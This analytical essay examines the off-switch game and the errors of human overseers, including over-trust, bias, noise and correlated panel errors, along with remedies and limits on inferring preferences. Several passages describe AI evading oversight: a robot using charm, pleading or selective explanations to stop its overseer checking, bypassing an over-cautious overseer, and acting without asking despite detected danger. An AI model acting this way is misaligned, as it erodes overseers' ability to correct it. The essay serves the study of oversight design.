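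The machine's record can also look better to the overseer than it is. Once she stops checking, she learns of a harmful action only if the damage becomes visible. If an action leaks a password that nobody has used yet, she sees another success and becomes even less likely to check the next request.

A machine can affect c without improving its record. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites research in which politeness, speech and human-like faces increased people's trust in robots. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations also made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

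Two experiments measured how a robot's behaviour affects a person who has to switch it off. In one, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play a game with a talking robot cat whose helpfulness and manners varied, then turn it off with a dial while it begged them not to. People hesitated for about 35 seconds when the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and for about 12 seconds when it had been neither. If harm spreads evenly over a minute, the shorter delay lets through a fifth of it and the longer one nearly three fifths. The robot's intelligence and agreeableness would therefore raise m in the earlier conditions from 0.2 to 0.58, even though everybody switched it off in the end.

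Every robot in that experiment pleaded, but Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) varied whether the robot pleaded. After 85 people had worked with a small humanoid robot, the researchers told them they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot objected and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to press the button as people who heard no objection. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will.

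Nothing bad would have happened if the robot had stayed on, so the experiment doesn't show that 30% of people would spare a dangerous machine. The participants also may not have trusted the robot's judgement. But pity affects Δ in the same way as over-trust if it makes the overseer permit actions regardless of their value. With c = 0.3, G = 8 and L = 4, deferring is worth 6.8 instead of 8. A robot that serves its overseer and respects her judgement therefore has a reason not to plead, since pleading makes her answers less useful to it.

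That reason disappears when the robot thinks she refuses too much. A robot that would do better by bypassing an over-cautious overseer, but cannot reach the switch, gains just as much by making her stop checking. In this case, her willingness to use the switch needs protection as well as the switch itself. The robot could weaken that willingness through charm or selective explanations, which may look like good product design.

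### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to make the overseer form her own judgement before she sees the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others, one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that showed it only on request. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the AI's help. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

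Even if forced judgement brought c down to 0, it would not correct the overseer's other errors. With G = 8 and L = 4, an overseer with f = m = 0.2 has a Δ of 0.16 when c is 0.9 and 1.6 when she always judges for herself. With G = 9.5 and L = 1, the same drop in c changes Δ from −0.11 to −1.1, because the losses from her groundless refusals outweigh the harm she prevents. Forced judgement is therefore useful only where her judgement is good enough. It is also impractical for hundreds of small requests a day, so a designer would have to reserve it for a few important ones.

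An older approach is to give people the whole task back from time to time. Farrell and Lewandowsky, in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, treat it as established that this prevents complacency, and their computer model of attention reproduces the effect. The method suits a pilot who can fly the plane by hand better than an overseer who asked for the robot's help because she couldn't do the task.

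Seeded errors are mistakes that designers deliberately place among the real proposals. They measure c among harmful proposals, as Anthropic's planted command did, and can also keep people alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. In a simulated baggage screening task, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback reduced misses.

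The rarity of targets mostly affected how readily people said yes, not how well they could tell targets from other objects. Seeding should therefore act like a shift in the threshold b, reducing missed shutdowns but increasing false ones. This can still be worthwhile. For example, with G = 8 and L = 4, lowering c from 0.9 to 0.5 raises Δ as long as the overseer's groundless refusals start at zero and stay below 20% of decisions.

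There is less direct evidence on machine advice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated diagnostic aid, and exposed some of them to the aid's failures during training. Those people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. The trial shows that encountering errors can lead people to check more, but it was too small and short to show how long the effect lasts.

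Warnings are the weakest remedy. In AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), Dratsch said that radiologists could use his results to be more critical of AI suggestions. That seems optimistic given Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about instructions, and given the volunteers who followed a guide robot after hearing that it had broken down. The robot could instead give the warning itself when it matters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' view that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". To give that warning, a robot must be able to detect its own malfunction.

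Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to ensure that overseers can stay aware of automation bias and can stop the system. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that this requirement was delayed. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

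A designer can also take routine approvals away from people. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having them review everything as well would have raised the total to only 89.6%. In flagged sessions from real use, serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic does not report how often the check wrongly blocks safe commands, and without this rate, f, we cannot use the game to determine whether an agent should defer to the check.

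Willison prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that would allow serious damage. This lowers L, the harm a bad proposal does if accepted, but does not change c, the share of harmful proposals the overseer accepts unchecked. If c is 90%, cutting L from 4 to 1 reduces the expected harm from 3.6 to 0.9. With L still at 4, the overseer would have to check 77.5% of harmful proposals to achieve the same reduction.

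Distrust needs a different remedy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An off-switch interface could similarly let the overseer amend a proposal instead of only allowing or blocking it. That might reduce d, but feeling in control could also make her check less. The forecasting experiments were also not designed to measure whether people would stop a harmful action.

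## Why repetition and panels remove noise but not bias

The remedies for over-trust and distrust are meant to change how one overseer decides. A designer could instead collect more judgments, by asking the same overseer several times or by asking a panel. How much this helps depends on how much of the error is noise.

### What averaging does to each kind of error

Suppose an overseer's estimates of an action's value are too low by b on average and scatter around that average with standard deviation τ. Her mean squared error is the average squared distance between her estimate and the truth. A standard identity in statistics splits it in two:

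mean squared error = bias² + variance = b² + τ².

If n estimates share the bias but scatter independently, the mean squared error of their average is

b² + τ²/n.

With b = 2 and τ = 4, one estimate has a mean squared error of 4 + 16 = 20. Averaging four estimates lowers it to 8 and averaging sixteen lowers it to 5, but no number of estimates gets it below 4.

Estimates that are too low by b have the same effect as shifting the threshold by b, so the earlier formula for Δ applies with τ²/n in place of τ². The table gives Δ for the robot with μ = 1 and σ = 2 when each estimate has noise τ = 4.

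| Estimates averaged | Unbiased (b = 0) | Over-cautious (b = 2.5) | Over-permissive (b = −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.17 | −0.21 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.32 | −0.18 | 0.05 |
| No limit | 0.40 | −0.17 | 0.03 |

Four unbiased estimates are enough to make the robot defer. The over-cautious panel never gets that far, however large it is.

The last column uses a threshold of −4, which is best for a single overseer with this much noise, as calculated earlier. Sixteen overseers with that threshold are slightly less useful to the robot than one, because averaging removes most of the noise that their permissiveness would offset. The best threshold for sixteen is −0.25, so a designer who enlarges a panel should also reconsider its members' threshold for pressing.

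### Bias and noise in a single decision

A robot that doesn't know b may be unable to tell the two errors apart. Let its uncertainty about b follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation ω. The overseer's unknown bias and her noise then add up to one bell-curve error, and the robot's estimate of her chance of allowing an action worth U is

P(allow) = Φ(U/√(τ² + ω²)).

An unbiased overseer with noise variance τ² + ω² has the same chance. Δ depends on the overseer only through this probability, so the robot should treat the two identically. For example, an overseer with no noise and ω = 4 gives the same Δ of −0.06 as an unbiased one with τ = 4.

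Noise and bias have different effects when the decision recurs. Suppose the robot proposes an action worth +2 ten times. For either overseer, it puts the chance of a press at 31% each time. The noisy overseer will probably press about three times, and the chance that she presses all ten times is below one in 100,000. The biased overseer has a 31% chance of pressing all ten times and otherwise never presses. The expected loss is the same, but the biased overseer's errors occur together. With ten harmful actions, she may miss every one, which is much worse than a few scattered misses if the harms compound. Repeated presses also give the robot some evidence about b.

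### Panels that vote

A shutdown decision is yes or no, so a panel would usually vote. The classic argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: the voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are right more often than wrong, and err independently. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the panel grows, with a probability that approaches certainty.

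Take five overseers who each err 20% of the time. The majority errs only if at least three of them do, which has a probability of

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%.

For the robot with G = 8 and L = 4, replacing one such overseer with the panel raises Δ from 1.6 to 3.3.

Now suppose each overseer errs 60% of the time on some class of cases, perhaps those where the harms arrive long after the benefits. By the same calculation, the majority errs 68% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever answer the members tend towards, which here is the wrong one.

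A low average error rate can hide such a class. If the class makes up a tenth of all cases and each overseer errs 20% of the time overall, each errs about 15.6% of the time on the remaining cases. A majority vote of five overseers is then wrong in 9.5% of all cases, and over 70% of its mistakes fall in the difficult tenth. A panel of nine lowers the error rate to 7.9%, but a very large panel raises it to 10%, because it is nearly always right about the ordinary cases and nearly always wrong about the difficult ones.

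A different voting rule can compensate for a bias if the designer knows its direction. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) builds on Sah and Stiglitz's economic model of organisations that screen proposals. Requiring unanimous approval stops more bad proposals but also more good ones, while requiring only one approval lets more of both through. The best rule depends on the members' error rates and on how bad each kind of mistake is.

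Suppose five over-cautious overseers each block 60% of good actions but let only 5% of harmful ones through. With G = 8 and L = 4, Δ is −1 for a single overseer and −1.5 for a majority vote. If one approval is enough to let the robot act, the panel blocks only 8% of good actions but allows 23% of harmful ones, and Δ rises to 2.5. The members are as biased as before, but the rule works because each approves good actions eight times as often as harmful ones. If the designer misjudged the direction of the bias, the same rule would do great damage. Five permissive overseers who each miss 60% of harmful actions would let 99% of them through.

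### Overseers who make the same mistakes

All of these panel figures assume independent errors. If the correlation between any two members' noise is r, the variance of their average is

τ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding people to the panel doesn't reduce the shared part, rτ². This shared error may change direction from one case to the next, so it isn't strictly a bias, but within a single case the panel can't average it away, just as it can't average away a bias.

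Overseers can come to share errors in many ways, even without talking to one another. They may have had the same training, face the same default on the same screen, or rely on the same information, including the robot's own account of what it proposes to do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a new influence of this kind on forecasters, a single authoritative AI that many people consult privately. If five overseers all follow one assistant in the same half of their cases, and the assistant errs 20% of the time, their majority errs 12.9% of the time instead of 5.8%.

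The most detailed measurements come from panels of AI models, not people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. He used a formula for the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, whereas independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

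"Wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Kohli also reports the humans' effective votes, which range from 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets. That suggests people share fewer errors than models do, although the comparison favors the annotators because their own majority defined the right answers.

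Li and Hai's study is closer to an off switch, because its 28 models had to approve or reject proposals whose quality the researchers knew. Asking the same model again was almost useless. The median correlation between its repeated answers was 1.00 on their scale, which measures the tendencies behind the votes, and a majority of three answers barely reduced the losses. Different models from different families still had a correlation of about 0.6. For members who are each right with probability p, Li and Hai give the error rate of an infinitely large majority as

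Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where ρ is that correlation and Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the result is 14%. An unlimited supply of such judges would lower the error rate only from 20% to 14%.

Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. In simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) finds that when the correlation is 0.5, all of them are wrong about 1.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would happen about five times in 100 million. Li and Hai add that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote if errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. This could happen on an off-switch panel if harmful proposals are the ones that look convincing to everybody.

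### Noise among professionals

Human experts disagree with one another much more than their managers expect. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe noise audits, in which professionals judge identical cases and the auditors compare their answers. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, an audit of one insurer found a median difference of 55% between the prices that underwriters set for the same policy, and 43% between the payouts that claims adjusters set for the same claim. When the three asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

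If robot overseers disagree this much, second opinions could help a great deal. But a noise audit compares people only with one another. If every underwriter charged 20% too much, the audit would not reveal it. A designer could audit overseers the same way, by showing them identical proposals. To find a bias they share, she would also need proposals whose value she already knows.

Noise and bias are also harder to separate than they look in the formula. Econlib reports that the book treats "pattern noise" as the largest source of noise in many systems. Pattern noise comes from how particular judges respond to particular kinds of case. One judge might always be severe with young burglars and another always lenient. Each of them has a bias by the definition used for overseers so far, and their differences are noise only for a court that assigns cases at random.

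The same ambiguity affects the choice between asking one overseer repeatedly and asking several. Let B be the average bias of everyone who might oversee the robot, let ω now measure how much individuals' biases vary around B, and let τ be the noise in each person's answers. The expected squared error is then

B² + ω² + τ²/n, if one randomly chosen overseer answers n times;

B² + (ω² + τ²)/n, if n overseers answer once each.

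With B = 1, ω = 2 and τ = 3, a single answer has an expected squared error of 14. Averaging nine answers from one person reduces it to 6, and averaging nine from different people reduces it to 2.4. A panel therefore averages out individual biases, leaving only the bias its members share. Repeated answers from one person would probably help even less than the formula implies, because she may remember her earlier answers.

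How much error looks like noise also depends on how finely the cases are sorted. The short-sighted overseer described earlier looked noisy when all her decisions were counted together. Kohli cites earlier research showing that human disagreement about sentence pairs is also systematic. Measured noise is therefore best treated as an upper limit, since sorting the cases better may show that part of it is predictable.

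### When a second opinion comes too late

Some shutdown decisions arise only once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that restoring an AI agent to an earlier state doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. Repeatedly reconsidering a payment after it has been sent doesn't recover the money.

Consulting a panel also takes time. Suppose the robot with G = 8 and L = 4 can ask either one overseer who errs 20% of the time and answers at once, or a slower panel of five such people. If the robot waits for approval, the delay may reduce the benefit of a good action, but the panel is still better if the delay removes less than about 23% of that benefit. If the robot keeps working while the panel deliberates, some of the harm happens before the verdict. When benefits and harms build up at the same rate, the single overseer is better once more than about half of the effects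 occur during the wait.

A designer could avoid part of this trade-off by letting one overseer stop the robot immediately and having a separate panel decide whether to restart it. If the error rates are the same and a pause loses nothing, Δ is 2.9, compared with 1.6 for the single overseer and 3.3 for a panel that decides instantly. This arrangement corrects false shutdowns but not missed ones, because the panel never sees the actions that the first overseer allows. It suits tasks that can be paused safely, so it would be a poor choice for a robot performing surgery.

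Reviewers' time is also limited. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. Assigning five reviewers to each of those cases would require an average of about 1.5 reviews per task for the first system and 2 for the second. Panels are therefore realistic only for a small number of important decisions.

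### Repeated games with one overseer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a second human would complicate the off-switch game, and they leave that case out. Two later games have the robot meet a single human repeatedly, which raises the question of whether her mistakes last.

In *The Oversight Game* (October 2025), by Overman and Bayati, the AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. She can correct the AI only if it asks and she oversees. The model has no parameter for her noise or bias. She makes mistakes because she is still learning when to oversee and the training method makes her try different choices.

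Those mistakes become rarer with training. In one experiment, an AI crosses a grid where lava has appeared since it learned its route. When the human intervenes, she picks a random move that avoids the lava, so her corrections may not help but are never dangerous. At first, about 15% of runs or steps measured in training involved a safety violation, but the rate fell to zero within 2,500 rounds. In the main experiment, a language model plays the human and learns to oversee 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. Both players learn from a reward that correctly penalises every unsafe action, but a biased person may not have such a reward.

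A lasting tendency does appear when Overman and Bayati set the human's penalty for overseeing at ten times the AI's penalty for asking. She then oversees about 32% of steps while the AI asks at about 40%, though violations still fall to zero. Her rule for making corrections, which training does not change, could introduce a more harmful bias. If that rule led her to approve delayed harms, she would repeat the mistake in every similar situation. The AI would then have reason to stop asking in those situations, since asking carries a penalty and would prevent nothing. Overman and Bayati do not test this case, but it follows from their rules.

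Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (July 2026) describes a human who can make the same error repeatedly. She knows what she values but not whether the robot's proposal is safe, and she relies on her initial estimate. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The operator puts the chance of damage at 30%, so the proposal seems worth +49 and she would allow it. The robot's sensors have detected the damage, but the robot goes ahead without asking because it expects her to approve anyway and asking would lower the payoff by 100.

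She would make the same misjudgment in every round if nothing changed her estimate. In this example, one round is enough to change her decision. She would stop the robot if she put the chance of damage above 34%, and even the mildest outcome that a damaged shelf can produce, a pick that looks normal at first, raises her estimate to 46%. But that round has an expected loss of 840.

The error lasts much longer when hazards are less obvious. Tong proves that the average number of rounds before the human changes her mind is between L′/η and (L′ + M)/η. L′ is the distance between her starting estimate and the 34% threshold, measured in log-odds. η is the average evidence each outcome provides, and M is the most one outcome can provide. Suppose she starts at 5%, and incidents follow 10% of hazardous actions and 5% of safe ones. The average is then between 110 and 144 rounds of harmful actions.

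The robot can shorten this by asking only when it knows of a danger, provided she understands what the question means. She then stops the action at once, or from the next round if she is slow to take the signal into account.

Over-caution could last even longer than over-confidence, because a shutdown in Tong's game produces no outcome for the operator to learn from. If the robot had to ask every time, an operator who greatly overestimated the danger would stop it in every round and never discover her mistake. But the actual game lets the robot act without asking when it knows its proposal is safe, and she can learn from the result.

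This learning changes only her beliefs about the robot's proposals. If she weighed losses too heavily when valuing the outcomes, more rounds would not help, because the game treats those values as what she really wants.

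## Why presses alone do not reveal a bias

A robot that learns from an overseer's presses has to separate what she wants from how she errs. In the two-parameter model, her chance of allowing an action is Φ((U − b)/τ), which depends on the action's value U, her threshold b and her noise τ only through the ratio (U − b)/τ. If she stops a certain kind of action 84% of the time, that ratio is about −1, but many combinations of U, b and τ give the same ratio.

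| Overseer | U | b | τ | Effect of a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the action | −2 | 0 | 2 | Prevents a harm of 2 |
| Mildly dislikes it, with less noise | −1 | 0 | 1 | Prevents a harm of 1 |
| Likes it but is over-cautious | +2 | 4 | 2 | Destroys a gain of 2 |

Watching her judge other kinds of action helps only partly. If b and τ stay the same throughout, the robot can learn how she ranks the actions and which differences between them are large. But adding the same amount to b and to every U leaves all her press rates unchanged, so the robot cannot find the zero point, which it needs to tell whether an action is better than being switched off.

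Noise around a known threshold is much easier to handle. If the robot knows that b is 0, any action she allows more than half the time is good. The robot can then work out τ from one kind of action whose value it knows. For example, if she allows actions worth +2 in 84% of cases, τ is 2. If b is also unknown, the robot needs two kinds of action with known values. If she allows actions worth +2 half the time and actions worth +6 in 84% of cases, b is 2 and τ is 4. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices. The standard formula in both fields also depends on value divided by the size of the noise.

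A robot can rely on its prior beliefs, but its conclusion will then depend on them however long it watches. Suppose two robots know τ and have seen enough presses to be sure that U − b is −1. Both started with the estimate μ = 1 and σ = 2 for the action, and neither knew which way the overseer leans. One assumed that her bias was probably small, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and now estimates U at about −0.9. The other allowed for a large bias, with a standard deviation of 4, and now estimates U at about +0.6. They disagree about whether she is right to press, and more presses will not resolve the disagreement.

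### Any preference can explain any behaviour

The two-parameter model assumes that the overseer is more likely to allow better actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can conclude without any such assumption. They describe a person by a pair consisting of a reward function, which is what she values, and a planner, which is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all her biases. A pair fits if its planner, given its reward function, produces the observed behaviour.

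Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, so the problem isn't a lack of data. Even then, every reward function fits the person's behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

Consider an overseer who always presses the switch.

| What she values | How she decides | What the robot can infer from a press |
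|---|---|---|
| Every action is harmful | Rationally | The action is harmful |
| Anything at all | Presses without looking | Nothing |
| Every action is good | Does the opposite of what she values | The action is good |
| Many actions are good, but none is worth more than 10 | Allows only actions worth more than 10 | The action is worth 10 or less |

The robot should stay off if the first row is true and bypass the overseer every time if the third row is true. If she presses without looking, the robot should follow its own estimate and bypass her whenever it expects to do more good than harm. All four rows predict another press, so the next press cannot help the robot choose among them.

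If the robot knew that the overseer was rational, it could settle many questions about her values by watching her in enough different situations. This doesn't work when her planner is unknown, because a planner can produce any behaviour in any situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an observer does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. In the off-switch game, suppose U could be anything from −1 to +1. The robot loses 1 if it acts when U is −1 or stays off when U is +1. If it tosses a coin to decide, it loses 0.5 on average in either case, and no other rule has a smaller average loss in the worst case.

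### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the person's behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

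- She values nothing, and her planner is just a copy of her behaviour.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and she always picks what she hates most.

A robot that accepted the second pair would consider every press correct by definition, including those of an overseer who presses without looking.

Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a rational person from one who does the opposite of what she values. If we reverse the sign of both the reward function and the planner in the correct pair, whatever it is, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few characters.

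The correct pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify which of the overseer's decisions are errors and how large each error is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects what she will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Similarly, the overseer who always presses may value most of what the robot does but have refused everything since it flooded her kitchen, which is a longer explanation than "she wants the robot off".

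Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but label its conclusion a conjecture. Their other results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program, though they would need to know the correct pair already. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make simplicity a reliable way to find the correct pair either.

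### What a designer can add

People often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. A designer could give a robot some of these assumptions, such as that an overseer does not want to be injured. If the overseer then allows an action that injures her, the robot can infer that she made a mistake.

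Shared psychology is a limited guide. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A robot with one group's assumptions could misjudge an overseer from the other.

The robot could also ask the overseer about her biases. But her answer is also behaviour, and a planner can produce false answers as easily as mistaken presses. People's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and most people have blind spots about their own biases. Augenblick and Rabin's participants foresaw little of their own present bias. Still, a designer who assumes that people are usually honest and partly self-aware can learn something from their answers.

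*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a related method in which the robot states in words what it thinks the person wants, and she corrects it with further demonstrations. The method allows that she may be more reliable about some aspects of a task than others, but it treats her errors as noise. A consistently over-cautious person could also give over-cautious corrections.

Knowing how an overseer reached a decision can help more than knowing the decision. In a poker example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want the money and judge by her cards, which suggest that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge by his confidence, which suggests that he will. Both explanations fit the call, although the goals are opposite. An observer who knew whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner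 could tell which goal she had. Similarly, a record showing that an overseer pressed before the proposal appeared on her screen would rule out the explanation that she disliked its content.

Test proposals with known values are the most direct remedy, as the calculation of b and τ showed, but they work only if the overseer judges them as she judges real ones. A short-sighted overseer would pass any test in which all the consequences arrive at once. Somebody must also decide the right answers, which is easy for a command that wipes a database and hard for a proposal to move her savings.

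### A rational overseer who lacks information

An overseer can also make predictable mistakes without being biased or wanting anything unusual, because she sees less than the robot does. In the file-deletion example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the human knows only whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the robot knows only whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

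| Version | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always asks her, so its question carries no information about the code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, and she presses the switch. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, and she allows it. Both decisions are the best she can make with what she knows.

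When the robot has the legacy code, the human stops it on version 1.0, where the code would have worked, and allows it on version 2.0, where the code fails. Someone who could see both the version and the code would find her wrong every time in these cases, so this perfectly rational human looks exactly like one who does the opposite of what she values. The robot can't see the version, so she looks purely random to it, because she stops half of its proposals whichever code it has.

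Asking every time is worth 1 on average. The best joint plan, worth 7/4, is for the robot to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. She can then infer that any question concerns modern code, and she decides correctly whenever it asks. If the robot could tell her which code it had, she would get all four cases right, which is worth 2. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves more generally that always deferring is among the best plans when the robot can pass on everything it has observed.

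Telling her more therefore also tests whether missing information caused her mistakes. If her presses change once she knows the type of code, it caused at least some of them. If her presses stay the same, bias and preference remain possible explanations. The test works only if she understands and believes what the robot tells her, and an overseer who distrusts machines may not believe it.

A robot may ask its overseer less often when she has better information. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number, and the plan is worth 1. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is worth 4/3, but the robot now runs one of the two types of code without asking. It asks her only about the other type, so a designer who compared her press rates before and after she got the extra information could mistake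 the effect of this selection for a change in her judgement.

Economists often attribute apparent noise to missing information, usually information that the observer lacks. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, each person makes her best choice, but her choices look random because the observer cannot see everything she sees. A robot should consider this possibility before it calls an overseer noisy.

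### Programs that infer values and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that infers a person's preferences together with her false beliefs and her present bias. The program takes as input the route she walks through a small town with two donut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café. It then calculates how probable each of many possible people is, given that route. These possible people differ in their tastes, their beliefs about which places are open, how noisily they choose and how strongly they favour the present.

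A single press of a switch gives much less information about a person's biases than the route they take somewhere. Someone who sets out for a café by the shortest path and stops at a donut shop on the way may have given in to temptation. Someone who takes a longer path that avoids the donut shop may have foreseen the temptation. The closest equivalent to this detour is the day's notice that a short-sighted overseer might require before her own cancellations take effect.

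In one test, the walker chose the donut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, whereas a version without present bias inferred that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% said she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement between the program and human judgement. But the 54% has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the true figure could be an even split, and the walker was fictional, so neither answer could be checked against her actual preferences.

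Another of their experiments suggests that people readily explain behaviour by missing information. When participants did not know whether the walker was well informed, they more often explained her route by a false belief, such as thinking that the noodle shop was open, or by an ordinary preference than by temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly. It could consider temptation only because its designers had included a formula for present bias. If such a program were given only an overseer's presses, and its list of biases omitted her real one, it would have to attribute her behaviour to something else on the list.

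A known bias can help an observer infer what a person prefers. In a simulated example by Chan and colleagues, a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so an observer cannot tell her preference from her path. An optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the reward she prefers.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid listing biases in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then used it to infer what she values. They simulated six people moving around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly, two had different forms of present bias, one had a short planning horizon, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version.

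The researchers compared several ways of inferring what these people valued. They scored each method by the reward an ideal planner would earn by acting on the inferred values, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives averages over all 12 simulated people.

| How the network modelled the person's planning | Score |
|---|---|
| Assumed that she planned perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed that she was Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
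| Learned it from tasks where it knew what she valued | 89.5% |
| Learned it without such tasks, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned it without such tasks or that starting point | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. With 8,000 demonstrations but no assumption about the person's competence, the network learned almost nothing useful about her values. Giving it her values for some tasks, or starting it near the assumption that she was rational, was enough to fix this. Both successful methods also assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption.

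The network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. For the person who planned perfectly, an exact planning program scored 98.1%, against 86.9% and 88.5% for the two successful learning methods. The exact program did not account for bias, yet it scored above 96% for four of the five biased people when they made no random errors. A biased walker usually still reaches the best square, so the observer can see where that square is. An overseer's presses don't reveal the best outcome in this way, because when she stops an action, the observer never sees its result. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, machines will need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as learning.

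### Testing the overseer instead of watching her

Recent work clarifies when more observation is useless and when an experiment can help. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches somebody still learning how to get what she wants, and they prove guarantees for some methods of inference. Her behaviour improves over time, but a lasting bias does not fade in this way.

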